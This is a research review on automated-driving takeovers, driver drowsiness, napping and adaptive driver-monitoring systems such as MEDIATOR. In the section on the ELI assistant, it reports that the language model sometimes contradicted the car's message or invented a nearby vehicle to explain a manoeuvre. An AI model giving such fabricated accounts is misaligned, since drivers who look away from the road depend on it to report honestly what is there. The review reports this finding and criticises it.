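In a production car, the Delft rule would rarely change how much time drivers get. The UN rules give Level 3 drivers at least 10 seconds in most cases, and the Delft rule gives more than that only when the predicted takeover time exceeds 4.70 seconds. Gomaa and colleagues cite an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 129 studies, for which the Delft rule would give 9.07 seconds. Adaptive budgets therefore matter mainly for the minority of drivers who are slow to take over.

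### When drivers get too much notice

A very long time budget would give nearly every driver enough time to take over, but researchers worry that drivers would take such early requests less seriously. A driver who looks up from a book and sees an empty road may think the request is a false alarm and go back to reading.

The evidence on timing takeover requests is mixed. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a nine-second interval led drivers to pay more attention to their other task, though the drivers preferred seven seconds. In another experiment, drivers preferred having four seconds left after taking over to having three, five or six. That is less than the Delft drivers wanted, so the best buffer probably depends on the traffic, the manoeuvre and how researchers ask the question. In the experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, some drivers waited until the countdown ran out, which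 was reasonable because they could see how long they had and nothing was in the way.

Repetition could make this worse, as it seems to have done with Autopilot's silent reminders. A driver who has had plenty of time for twenty comfortable takeovers may well wait longer before taking over the next time.

Early information seems to cause less trouble if it does not demand immediate action. In a simulator study (Janssen, 2017), drivers using their phones heard either a repeated burst or an increasing pulse well before an urgent takeover request. With either sound, they looked at the road more before the request and stopped using their phones earlier than drivers who had no warning.

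In a German doctoral thesis, Wiedemann recommends preparing drivers about 30 seconds before the takeover request and always showing the distance to the next point where the automation will reach its limit. Drivers could then decide whether to start another episode or wait. Wandtner found that drivers avoided starting tasks before takeovers they could predict.

A distance display is a preventive design that lets drivers find natural breaks in their own tasks, which they can judge better than software can. A sleeping or deeply absorbed driver won't look at it, so the car would still need a takeover request that is hard to miss.

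### Predicting how long a driver will take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review by the Delft group, points out that to set an adaptive time budget, the car must predict takeover time before it issues the request. The review considers two kinds of signal ready for use in cars: where the driver is looking, and physical readiness as measured by sensors such as those on the steering wheel and pedals.

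Many models only sort drivers into classes by takeover time. *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 model by Pakdamanian and colleagues that put 93 per cent of takeovers into the correct class (under 3 seconds, 3 to 7 seconds, or over 7 seconds). These classes are too wide for setting a time budget. Under the Delft rule, drivers in the middle class need time budgets ranging from 8.3 to 12.3 seconds. A system that used only the class would have to plan for the slowest driver in it, and the top class has no upper limit.

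A 2022 model by Ayoub and colleagues predicts the average takeover times reported in published studies, with an average error of about half a second. But individual takeover times vary much more than these averages.

Liang and colleagues tried to predict individual takeover times in the Delft simulator. They used 13 driver characteristics, including age, driving skill and trust in automation, as well as *spare capacity*, the difference between how capable drivers felt and how demanding they found the takeover. The 13 characteristics did not significantly improve a model that already included spare capacity. The researchers conclude that monitoring drivers' mental state may work better than building detailed profiles of them. But drivers rated their spare capacity in a survey after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone, so a car would need another way to estimate it beforehand.

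Eye movements are one signal a car might use to time takeover requests. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured pupil size, how long drivers' eyes rested on one spot and how long they took to move between spots in the five seconds before a takeover request. They combined these measurements with the driver's age, sex and experience and the type of task and takeover. Their best model classified 81.8 per cent of reaction times correctly.

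That figure comes from a test on about a fifth of 108 trials, or 22, so the model got 18 right. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 93 per cent. The researchers split the trials at random, so the model had probably seen other trials by some of the same drivers. They had also excluded 60 of the original 168 trials, for reasons that included lost eye-tracking signals and abnormal responses. A car would need a default budget for drivers whose eyes it fails to track.

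Driver monitoring may work better if cameras record more than the eyes. *Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) combined views of the driver's head, hands and posture from three cameras and classified readiness to take over with up to 95.8 per cent accuracy on data from the Leeds driving simulator. The system can detect that a driver is holding something or leaning towards the passenger seat, which gaze alone may not show. However, it outputs only a readiness class, which a car would still have to convert into how many seconds of warning the driver needs.

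Bodily signals can give earlier information. In the AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023), 32 drivers played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car. Models predicted their takeover performance best from data on the last 9 to 14 seconds before the takeover. Skin conductance was the most useful signal, followed by heart rate. Both are harder than gaze to measure in a production car.

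Prediction errors carry straight through to the buffer:

actual buffer = planned buffer − (actual takeover time − predicted takeover time)

An adaptive time budget can leave a driver with a smaller buffer than a generous fixed budget would if the car underestimates how long the driver needs to take over. Suppose the car predicts 2 seconds and sets a budget of 8.35 seconds. If the driver takes 5 seconds, the buffer is 3.35 seconds instead of the expected 6.35. A fixed budget of 10 seconds would have left 5. Such underestimates do occur, as Liang and colleagues cite a 2021 model whose predictions were generally too short.

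A carmaker could reduce this risk by using predictions only to give drivers more time to take over. The car would allow 10 seconds as standard and ask earlier if the driver seemed likely to respond slowly. If it overestimated the time needed, it would interrupt some drivers' films a few seconds sooner than necessary. Drivers whose time was underestimated would still get the standard 10 seconds, so they would be no worse off than they are now.

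Even a perfect prediction of takeover time wouldn't show how well people drive afterwards. In the companion paper, Liang and colleagues found that situation awareness mainly helped drivers respond sooner, while spare capacity had more effect on the quality of the takeover. So a driver who responds quickly but is overwhelmed may still need more time than a slower, calmer one.

### When the car does not foresee its own limit

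All of these methods require the automation to detect in advance that the driver will have to take over. Some limits are easy to foresee. A map can show where a permitted stretch of motorway ends, and traffic reports may include roadworks. The car can then wait for a break in the driver's task and still leave plenty of time for the takeover.

When the car has to detect a hazard by itself, the time budget determines how far ahead it must recognise the problem. A budget of 9.30 seconds means 258 metres at 100 km/h and 336 metres at 130 km/h. The slowest takeover in the meta-analysis took 19.79 seconds. Under the Delft rule, a driver that slow would need a budget of about 25 seconds, or almost 700 metres at 100 km/h. A bend, a hill or a lorry can hide an obstacle until the car is much closer.

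Liang and colleagues accept this and say that adaptive budgets are mainly for situations that are not time-critical. If another car suddenly cuts in, the automation should issue a takeover request or take evasive action immediately. The time budget is then however much time the situation leaves. If that is 4 seconds and the driver needs 3, the buffer is 1 second, and correctly predicting the driver's takeover time can't enlarge it.

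A prediction might still help the car decide what to do. If the predicted takeover time is 6 seconds and only 4 remain, the car should start braking at once instead of waiting for the driver to respond. This works only if the automation has detected the hazard and can still brake safely. If it hasn't detected the hazard, it won't issue a takeover request, and the outcome depends on whether the driver is looking.

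The car can also help drivers use a short time budget better. In a second experiment reported by the AAA Foundation, 12 drivers took over in a simulator that put a red box around a side mirror whenever another vehicle was about to enter their blind spot. The box lasted four seconds and either flashed five times a second or stayed steady. Drivers were less likely to collide with another vehicle with the flashing box. The sample is tiny, but the approach doesn't require predicting takeover time. It does require working side sensors, which may still work well when the automation can no longer track the road ahead.

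## Tasks, conversation and rest as protection against drowsiness

A longer time budget helps a driver who is slow to take over, but it may not help much if the driver has fallen asleep. Carmakers could try to keep drivers awake by having the car give them something to do, talk to them or blow cool air at them. If the automation is good enough, the car could instead let drivers sleep and wake them early enough to take over.

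### How soon idle drivers become drowsy

In *Asleep at the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019) observed 60 people in a simulator over twelve five-minute periods. Some drove by hand, while others used the automation and had no other task. In each group, some drivers were short of sleep and the rest had only the monotony of the drive to tire them.

Drivers using automation showed signs of fatigue in their faces after 15 to 35 minutes, and several closed their eyes for long periods. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and then only after about 40 minutes. Vogelpohl and colleagues conclude that drivers cannot stay alert during long automated drives without a non-driving task.

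A road study by Audi from the late 2010s found similar times, but not for everyone. In *Highly automated driving*, Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues put 31 employees in the left-hand seat of a right-hand-drive car, behind a dummy steering wheel. An investigator hidden by a curtain drove the car on the A9 motorway. Two others sat in the back and rated the participant's drowsiness every two minutes from the face, eyes and movements. They rated participants as drowsy when their eyelids closed for one to two seconds at a time, and as extremely drowsy when their eyelids closed for at least four seconds.

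| Time since the start | Had become drowsy | Had become extremely drowsy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20% | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 47% | 17% |
| 45 minutes | 60% | 40% |
| 60 minutes | 73% | 57% |

Seven of the 30 participants the researchers could rate never became drowsy. The others became drowsy after about 30 minutes on average, but the times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 minutes. To encourage drowsiness, the researchers played relaxing music, asked participants to avoid caffeine for five hours beforehand, and banned phones, food and conversation. A commuter with a coffee and a phone would probably take longer to become drowsy.

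In a third experiment, *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019), fatigue appeared mainly after 20 to 40 minutes. A carmaker can therefore roughly predict when idle drivers will become fatigued, but not which drivers will.

### A quiz and a dull task

The right task can delay drowsiness. In another experiment from the late 2010s, *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues gave 56 BMW employees two rides in a simulated Level 3 car. On one ride, a tablet in the centre console showed a new letter every 10 to 15 seconds, and participants touched the screen whenever the letter was a "p". On the other, they answered multiple-choice quiz questions on the same tablet. After 25 minutes, the car requested a takeover because of an accident in its lane or a sensor failure in a bend.

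Ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale rose during the letter task but did not change significantly during the quiz. The share of time that drivers' eyes were closed followed the same pattern. Drivers also blinked less often during the quiz, but this is weaker evidence because people blink less when they read.

The letter task made people sleepy even though it gave them something to do, so the kind of task matters. The experiment did not include a ride without a task, but Weinbeer and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study in which drowsiness increased when drivers had no task and stayed level when they had a quiz.

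The quiz did not lead to better takeovers:

| Average takeover time | After the letter task | After the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Accident ahead | 2.65 s | 3.14 s |
| Sensor failure in a bend | 2.47 s | 2.31 s |

None of these differences was significant, and one driver crashed after each task. Each participant met each situation only once, so every row compares two groups of about 28 people. Such a comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if Cohen's *d* is about 0.75 or larger. The sleepier drivers were half a second faster when there was an accident ahead. This may be chance, but it is also consistent with drivers needing a moment to shift their attention from a quiz question.

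The rides may have been too short for fatigue to do harm. Jarosch, Bellem and Bengler (2019) later studied longer drives in *Effects of Task-Induced Fatigue in Prolonged Conditional Automated Driving* and found that monotonous tasks did impair takeovers.

### Why drowsy drivers can still react quickly

Other experiments also did not find slower takeovers among drowsy drivers. In the Audi study, nine people had their hands on the wheel after 1.74 seconds when alert, and after 1.49 seconds both when drowsy and when extremely drowsy. In the 2019 experiment on prolonged driving, takeovers after an hour were no worse in the fatigue condition than in the alert one.

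These results are less reassuring than they look, because the Audi participants only had to turn a dummy wheel to the left when stylised brake lights came on, and they had practised this twice. This task could not measure how well they would have driven. *Understanding the role of driver fatigue in takeover performance* (2026), a University of Nottingham thesis, concludes that fatigue harms drivers' control of the car more than it delays their response.

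Average response times can also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most. In the experiment by Vogelpohl and colleagues, sleep-deprived drivers switched off the automation after 3.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.4 seconds for drivers tired only by the long drive. About 30 per cent of the sleep-deprived drivers were slow and raised the average. Drivers with automation also took longer than manual drivers to check their speed, and more often stayed behind a braking car instead of overtaking it. Staying behind can be sensible, but the delay in checking their speed suggests that they were slow to work out what was happening.

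### When to offer a task

A car has a preventive design if it lets every driver play a game at Level 3, and an adaptive design if it offers the game only when the driver's eyelids droop. The onset times support prevention, because a car could offer everyone a quiz after about 15 minutes, before most idle drivers become drowsy. It would not need a camera, and drivers who are already reading or working could decline.

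A task that keeps drivers awake also takes their attention off the road, which rules out most games at Level 2. At Level 3, the distraction has to be weighed against the risk of the driver falling asleep. A driver absorbed in a quiz knows little about the traffic but will probably hear a takeover chime, while a driver who has dozed off may not. Hardly anyone is drowsy during the first few minutes of a drive, so a game at that point distracts the driver without preventing much drowsiness. It seems much more worthwhile after half an hour.

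Vogelpohl and colleagues suggest "controllable distraction", meaning tasks that the car can manage, as an alternative to monitoring drivers for fatigue. A quiz on the built-in screen suits this well because the car can stop it at once, and each answer is a natural break for a takeover request. The car could also detect when the driver stops answering.

### Watching the road without a task

In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) question whether a driver with nothing to do is calm and ready, as critics of in-car games tend to assume. At Villanova University in Pennsylvania, 38 people each took over driving six times in a simulator. A pedestrian had stepped into the road in half of the takeovers, and a crashed or stopped car blocked the left lane in the others. Before each takeover request, drivers had no task, held a conversation or did a spoken memory test like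 AdVitam's.

After each takeover, drivers rated their workload. In the pedestrian scenario, they gave these average ratings:

| Rating | No task | Conversation | Memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Effort | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Frustration | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Satisfaction with own performance | 6.1 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

All four differences between the memory test and no task were significant. For conversation, only the difference in effort was significant, and only just (*p* = 0.047). Azimi and colleagues argue that watching the road without a task is itself demanding, because drivers must stay ready for a rare event with nothing to structure their attention. They suggest that a light, defined task may keep drivers in a steadier state than a ban on tasks would. The Tesla drivers in Stapel's study reacted more slowly to tones while supervising the automation, which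 also suggests that watching takes effort.

The physical measurements support this argument less than Azimi and colleagues think. They counted fewer brief rises in skin conductance when drivers had a task, but the number per minute did not differ, so the periods with a task may just have been shorter. A measure of blood oxygen at the front of the brain fell significantly in only two of the four combinations of task and hazard.

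Azimi and colleagues offer another explanation, that drivers may have neglected the tasks and watched the road because they expected a takeover. If so, the ratings would be weak evidence about the benefit of having a task. The memory test is also demanding, so the experiment did not really try the light task that the researchers recommend.

The tasks hardly changed the takeovers. Without a task, drivers needed about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and about 9 seconds to deal with the crash. A task changed the pedestrian time by less than half a second. These times start at the driver's first control action, so they leave out any delay in responding to the request. The experiment is a good reason to stop treating "no task" as a neutral baseline, but it does not show that a task makes drivers safer.

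### Requests to check the road, and cool air

A car can interrupt the monotony by periodically prompting drivers to look at the road, and perhaps to press a button once they have. Prompts on a fixed schedule are preventive, but the car could also prompt drivers when their eyelids droop or traffic gets heavier. Unlike a quiz, these prompts draw attention towards the road. A missed response also lets the car detect, without a camera, that the driver may be asleep.

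The closest evidence for periodically asking drivers to check the road and press a button is Köhn's experiment, in which interrupting a film to show the road led to faster takeovers. But drivers might learn to press the button without looking, much as Autopilot users learned to nudge the wheel. A request every five minutes would also interrupt them twelve times an hour, nearly always on an uneventful road.

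Cool air on the face or chest narrows the blood vessels in the skin and can raise arousal for a while, whatever the driver is looking at or listening to. Short bursts make more sense than constant cooling, because people get used to a steady temperature and few would want a permanently cold cabin. A car could release these bursts on a timer or when it detects drowsiness.

Cooling the driver does not make up for lost sleep. It is better suited to passive fatigue, which comes from monotony, but the monotony continues after the air stops. A useful experiment would therefore measure sleepiness both during the burst of cool air and ten minutes after it. The same applies to vibration and scent, which can rouse a driver but do not relieve the monotony.

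### A co-driver that talks

Conversation gives drivers something to do while leaving their eyes free. The idea predates language models, but they let a car converse without a script. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) tested such an assistant as a way to counter passive fatigue during Level 3 driving. Users found it helpful, but their preferences fell into three groups, so a single talkative assistant is unlikely to suit everyone.

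*ELI* (Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that talks with the driver about the driving itself. When the car plans to change lanes or merge at a junction, the assistant explains why and gives the driver three to five seconds to agree, object or suggest something else. Drivers can also make proposals or report hazards. A small language model translates what they say into a fixed set of messages, and separate software decides whether a manoeuvre is safe. A driver's command for an emergency stop bypasses the language model.

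At the University of Puerto Rico, 28 people tried ELI on one simulated route and ordinary takeover requests without speech on another. Each person spoke to ELI about 18 times. On the route outside the city, their skin conductance rose with ELI and fell below its starting level with ordinary requests. In the city, the difference was small. Heart rhythms also suggested higher arousal with ELI.

Vasquez and colleagues interpret this as a sign that conversation kept drivers engaged. They may be right, but talking changes breathing, which in turn changes heart rhythm, so part of the effect could come from speech alone. The researchers did not measure sleepiness during the rides, and the city route lasted only about eight minutes, too short for most people to become drowsy. It is not known whether ELI would keep someone awake for an hour.

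The safety results need similar caution. There were four collisions outside the city with ELI and six with ordinary requests. There were no collisions in the city, but cars left their lane four times as often with ordinary requests as with ELI. People with ordinary requests also drove by hand more often, so the comparison partly reflects differences between automated and manual driving. All four collisions with ELI happened after the driver had taken control, two of them in the middle of a turn.

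Drivers rated ELI higher on all four questions about trust and understanding, but the difference was significant only for how consistent and predictable they found the system (4.9 compared with 4.1, *p* = 0.022, not corrected for the four comparisons).

ELI treats silence as agreement. Drivers let the response time run out in 71 per cent of lane-change proposals and 58 per cent of merges. Most of them were presumably content with the car's plan, but ELI would also have interpreted a sleeping driver's silence as agreement. To protect against drowsiness, the car would need to require an answer now and then.

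The language model also misinterpreted 14 of 163 commands, and in 17 of 214 spoken explanations it contradicted the car's message or added to it, for example by inventing a nearby vehicle to explain why a lane change was not possible. A false explanation could mislead a driver who has looked away from the road and depends on the assistant to know what is there. One participant said they would trust the system more even when sleepy, which a Level 3 car should not encourage.

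### Persuading drivers to change what they are doing

An assistant can also try to dissuade drivers from an unsuitable task. *Driver Assistant* (2025) describes an adaptive system that uses a language model to determine whether to intervene, based on the road conditions and the driver's task. Its six strategies include describing a hazard ahead, emphasising the risk, making a choice on the driver's behalf and appealing to social ties.

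To check the model's judgement, the researchers had it write 30 combinations of road conditions and tasks. The model and three experienced drivers who were experts on Level 3 then decided which combinations called for persuasion. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.66 to 0.72 between the model and each driver, and 0.79 to 0.87 between pairs of drivers. If half of the combinations called for persuasion, the model would have disagreed with each driver on four or five of the 30, and any two drivers would have disagreed on two or three.

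That is fairly good agreement, though the model evaluated cases it had generated itself, and real traffic is messier. The check also covered only when to speak, not whether drivers would put down their phones or still listen after a month of advice. A driver who is drowsy because the current task is dull might welcome a suggestion for a better one more than a warning.

### Letting the driver sleep

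All of these measures postpone sleep, whereas a nap reduces the need for it. Drivers could nap only in cars with Level 4 automation or above, and there is demand for such cars. In an online study by Tomzig, Edelmann and colleagues, *The potential of napping in automated driving*, 40 per cent of participants said they intended to sleep during automated driving. Many wanted the car to wake them before the end of the drive.

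People who have just woken are slow and groggy, a state called *sleep inertia*. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) studied it in 24 people in a simulator in Würzburg, Germany. Participants came on three evenings after sleeping about four hours the night before. They had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap in a seat reclined to 45 degrees while the car drove. EEG recordings showed whether they were asleep and how deeply.

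The car then raised the seat, sounded a tone and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. Participants took over by pressing a button on the wheel. If they did not press it within 30 seconds, the car stopped.

They took 16.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4, including drives when they had stayed awake or woken early. At 130 km/h, a car covers almost 600 metres in that time. If the times followed a bell curve, about five in six were longer than the 10 seconds that UN rules usually guarantee at Level 3. People might have hurried more if given only 10 seconds, but that is clearly too short for a sleeping driver, even if it is enough for one watching a film.

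Drivers could press the button before they were fully awake. During the takeover and for the next 30 seconds, EEG showed stronger slow brain waves, which are typical of sleep, in people woken from stable or deep sleep than in people who had already been awake. The difference was no longer significant after that, but the woken drivers still made more errors over the following minutes of city driving.

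Their hearts also beat about 9.5 times a minute faster in the first half-minute of manual driving. Tomzig and colleagues call this an "arousal paradox" because people felt sleepier and their brain activity suggested they were, yet their bodies were more aroused. They suspect the cause was stress from suddenly having to drive while groggy. The finding also weakens the case for ELI, because signs of bodily arousal do not prove that a driver is alert.

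*Strategic naps in automated driving* (2025), the companion paper by Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, found that takeovers were slowest after light sleep, but drivers woken from deeper sleep made more errors. Stress may explain this odd result if it made the deeper sleepers rush. A carmaker that judged its wake-up system by takeover time alone could choose the more dangerous version.

### How early to wake a sleeping driver

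The "NASA nap" limits pilots' naps during a flight to 40 minutes so that they do not reach deep sleep. The same limit would be simple to build into a car, since it needs only a clock. In the Würzburg experiment, however, longer naps led to slower takeovers but not to more errors or greater sleepiness. Depth of sleep predicted errors and sleepiness better than nap length did, and people take different amounts of time to reach a given depth.

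The researchers therefore recommend an adaptive design in which the car tracks how deeply the driver is sleeping. They measured sleep depth with scalp electrodes, which few drivers would wear for a nap. They also have little data on the deepest sleep, because they woke people from it only three times. Someone who sleeps well in their own car might reach it more often.

An easier option is to wake drivers some time before they have to take over, as Tomzig and colleagues recommend. They also mention light that brightens gradually like a sunrise, which other studies have found to reduce sleep inertia. Aviation guidelines advise pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking, and the incident that followed injured seven passengers. Investigators identified sleep inertia as the main cause.

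There is no single safe waiting time. A review for EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, covered 45 studies of how long sleep inertia lasts, and some reported durations as short as zero. The Würzburg results suggest that 30 seconds is enough for most people to press a button but not to drive well. If a carmaker adopted the lower aviation figure of 15 minutes, a car travelling at 130 km/h would have to wake the driver more than 32 km before the handover. It can do that only for handovers it can predict. Otherwise, it has to handle the situation or stop without the driver.

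Even then, sleeping may be better than struggling to stay awake. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep in automated driving*, found that sleepy drivers got steadily worse the longer they drove, while drivers who had just woken performed at a fairly constant low level. The benefits of a nap came only after this poor start, so a nap makes more sense before a long stretch of manual driving than before the last ten minutes of a trip.

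## Research vehicles that choose among several responses

A drowsy driver might need conversation, a break or sleep, depending on what caused the drowsiness and how long the automation can keep driving. Several research projects have built cars that estimate the state of both the driver and the automation and then choose a response.

### The 1997 proposal

Hancock and Verwey (1997), in *Fatigue, Workload and Adaptive Driver Systems*, set out the case for such cars long before automated driving was on sale. They write that the simple answer to fatigued driving is not to allow it, but that society does not want to hear this. Lawmakers can limit a lorry driver's hours at the wheel, but not what the driver does at home. The practical aim is therefore to protect tired drivers from the consequences of their mistakes.

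Hancock and Verwey treat fatigue and workload as closely related. In their model, people perform best when information reaches them at a comfortable rate and in a manageable form. Fatigue comes from spending a long time with too much or too little information under repetitive conditions. They cite experiments in which watching a nearly unchanging display was hard work, and became harder the longer it lasted. If both extremes tire drivers, an adaptive system could guard against both.

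Two European projects addressed opposite extremes of driver workload. GIDS dealt with overload. The phone, navigation system and other devices sent their messages to a central scheduler instead of directly to the driver, along with each message's priority and the time a driver would need to take it in. The scheduler released one message at a time and held back unimportant ones on a roundabout, for example. It estimated the driver's workload from a look-up table of driving situations instead of measuring it. In early tests with experienced drivers, these estimates were good for visual workload but much poorer for mental workload.

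The SAVE project dealt with drivers who were drowsy, drunk or ill. Its system was meant to warn those who could still respond and to stop the car at the roadside for those who could not. The project was only six months old when Hancock and Verwey wrote about it, so they had no results to report.

They also warn that drivers adapt to their cars, so an engineer can never be sure how a driver will respond to a car that adapts as well. In the extreme case, driver and car keep adjusting to each other and the combination becomes unstable. For example, a car might take over some of a tired driver's work. With less to do, the driver gets more tired, so the car takes over more. The car could also interfere with what drivers do to keep themselves going on long trips, such as singing or switching on the radio, if it muted the radio to reduce workload.

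Hancock and Verwey thought that cars would need both dynamic adaptation, in which the car's behaviour changes during use, and static adaptation, in which designers fit the car to what people in general can do and its behaviour then stays fixed. Static adaptation is close to what this report calls prophylactic design.

### How the Mediator system decides who should drive

MEDIATOR, a European Union project that ran from 2019 to 2023, developed a system that mediates between the driver and the automation. Its software estimates which of them is fitter to drive, both now and in the near future. The system uses three modes of automated driving, which the project defined by what the driver may do:

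| Mode | Closest SAE level | What the driver may do |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous Mediation | 2 | Let the car steer, but supervise it at all times |
| Driver Standby | 3 | Look away, but be ready to take over within seconds |
| Time to Sleep | 4 | Sleep, and take over after some minutes' notice |

One module estimates how long the driver will remain fit to drive or, if the driver is already unfit, how long recovery would take. It also gives the reason, such as fatigue or distraction, and lists actions that might help. A second module makes similar estimates for the automation, using information about the road, traffic and weather. A central module compares the two and selects an action, and the interface module carries it out. The aim is that one of the two is always fit enough to drive. Before a handover to the driver, this means:

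driver's recovery time < time until the automation becomes unfit

Suppose a driver becomes drowsy in Driver Standby on a country road, 20 minutes before the automation reaches its limit. The times are illustrative, but the steps are those of the Mediator system:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors pick up signs of drowsiness |
| Estimate | The driver needs about five minutes to recover, and the automation can drive for another 20 |
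| Decide | The automation keeps control |
| Select | There is time to spare, so the software picks a mild alert |
| Execute | The car shows a message, speaks and vibrates the seat belt |
| Monitor | The software checks whether the driver becomes more alert |
| Adjust | If not, the alert grows stronger and the car advises a rest |

The car would respond differently to the same drowsiness in other modes. If the driver were steering by hand, it would propose switching to automation. In Time to Sleep, it would let the driver doze and give a wake-up alert before the mode ended. In Continuous Mediation, it would try to keep the driver involved in supervising.

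*Guidelines for monitoring degraded driver performance* (Ahlström, De Winkel and colleagues, 2023) explains that the same methods detect every kind of fatigue but the remedies differ. Even a car that detects fatigue perfectly may therefore choose a response that makes the fatigue worse if it mistakes the cause. Information about the driver's recent sleep and time at the wheel would help, but the car can measure only time at the wheel without asking the driver or connecting to another device.

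Switching a drowsy driver to automation removes the activity that was helping to keep them awake. The switch therefore makes most sense if the automation can finish the journey, drive long enough for a proper nap, or reach a place to stop.

### The simulator trials

*Results of the MEDIATOR driving simulator evaluation studies*, by Borowsky, Schwarz-Chassidim and colleagues, summarises three experiments. In one, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, some drivers played a spoken and visual trivia game while supervising Level 2 automation. They maintained better situation awareness than drivers without the game, but physiological measurements and questionnaires showed no difference in fatigue. The game may have improved awareness by keeping drivers mentally engaged, but the result does not support using it to prevent fatigue.

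The system also alerted drivers to road hazards. The alerts drew their attention to the hazards whether or not they had been playing, and the benefits remained when the drivers returned a week later.

In the third experiment, at Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany, people aged 19 to 75 tried the system in situations where automation would be convenient, such as traffic jams. They gave it 85 out of 100 for usability, and 88 per cent intended to use it in future cars. They preferred automated driving with the system to manual driving without it, so they may have been as enthusiastic about the automation as about the interface.

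### The road trials

*Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) reports three trials on public roads. In the first, a design test in Italy, each of 16 participants sat behind a dummy steering wheel in a Jeep while a professional driver drove from the other front seat. When the researchers asked them to imagine becoming drowsy, participants wanted the alerts to escalate faster and valued the vibrating seat belt, although some found it too strong.

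The main trial took place near Linköping in Sweden with the same kind of car. Fifty people each rode about 82 km on two separate days, once with the Mediator interface and once with a basic interface of simple icons and sounds. Thirteen of them came straight from a night shift. Participants knew that the person in the right-hand seat was driving, and the researchers asked them to behave as if the car were automated.

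| Measure | Basic interface | Mediator interface |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time distracted while supervising (median) | 1.12% | 0.67% |
| Longest distraction while supervising (median) | 1.8 s | 1.0 s |
| Prompts needed to switch from supervising to Standby | 22 | 7 |
| Prompts needed to switch from Standby to supervising | 21 | 8 |
| Prompts needed to switch from supervising to manual driving | 40 | 32 |

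The distraction figures come from 27 people during about seven minutes of city driving. Both differences were statistically significant, but the Mediator interface reduced distracted time by only about two seconds, from 4.7 seconds (1.12 per cent of the drive) to 2.8 (0.67 per cent). The software counted people as distracted only after they had looked away for longer than an allowance of roughly two seconds. The reduction in the longest distraction probably matters more for safety. The basic interface had neither distraction warnings nor a countdown to the next change of mode, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these two features.

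An experimenter in the back seat prompted participants who did not change mode. The Mediator interface clearly helped with planned changes. But when the automation failed suddenly and participants had to switch to manual driving, the experimenter had to prompt 32 of the 41 people with usable records, even with the Mediator interface. This suggests that a beep and a message about lane markings were not enough to tell people what to do. It does not predict how many drivers would fail to take over on the road, where they would feel the car drift and have working controls.

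The Mediator interface had no measurable effect on fatigue. Sleepiness rose with distance at the same rate under both interfaces, and neither sleepiness ratings nor heart rate changed significantly after a fatigue warning. The trial also did not test whether the system could decide by itself when to warn. Software estimated sleepiness from heart rhythm, but the experimenter combined this estimate with participants' own ratings and triggered the warnings by hand.

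The only apparent success came at the end of Time to Sleep, when the car alerted tired participants that they would soon have to be on standby. Ratings on the nine-point sleepiness scale fell by an average of 0.57 points (0.26 among the shift workers and 0.68 among the others). Fiorentino and colleagues conclude that the alert somewhat reduced fatigue caused by the task but not fatigue caused by lost sleep. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. Only 16 of the 86 drives they analysed included the alert, and ratings had already begun to fall before the alert, as the car approached the city and traffic grew denser. People who received it had also just reported being very sleepy, and extreme ratings tend to be followed by milder ones anyway.

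When participants chose between the interfaces at the end, 71 per cent said they would rather buy the Mediator one and 66 per cent said they trusted it more. However, questionnaires after each drive showed no overall difference in usability, trust or workload. Older participants tended to prefer the basic interface and reported more workload with the Mediator one, whereas in Chemnitz the older groups had been slightly more positive. The Chemnitz participants had no simpler interface to compare it with, which may explain the difference.

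The third trial came closest to a working system. Seven professional drivers each drove a one-hour route ten times in a car with real Level 2 automation, and the software made its own estimates and decisions. It predicted well how long the automation would remain available. The distraction warnings were too sensitive, and drivers' comfort ratings fell in the last four drives, when the warnings were on. One driver said they would use the system in a private car, but "without annoying beeping". Takeover times were similar with and without the system, though seven drivers are too few to rule out a difference.

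### ADAS&ME, HADRIAN and KARLI

ADAS&ME, an EU project that ended in 2020, built systems for cars, lorries, buses and motorcycles. These systems used signs of sleepiness, stress, distraction and strong emotion to adapt warnings and help determine when control should pass between person and vehicle.

HADRIAN, also funded by the EU, developed a "fluid interface" that adapts the information it presents to the driver's state and the road ahead. KARLI, a German project, used machine learning to assess whether a driver's behaviour suits the current level of automation. Such a system could prompt a driver who is reading at Level 2 but not at Level 3.

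These projects produced demonstrators, which can show that sensors, software and displays work together. Finding out whether drivers do any better requires comparing the system with a simpler interface, as was done in Sweden.

### What the experts proposed

*HMI Design in the Context of DMS and Automation* (McKerral, Mulhall and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about how cars should respond to impaired drivers, held at a 2023 conference in Germany. Thirteen participants discussed distraction and ten discussed drowsiness. They came from universities, government bodies and carmakers, and many were research students. Each group collected ideas without regard to practicality, then worked out how to implement them, then looked for risks.

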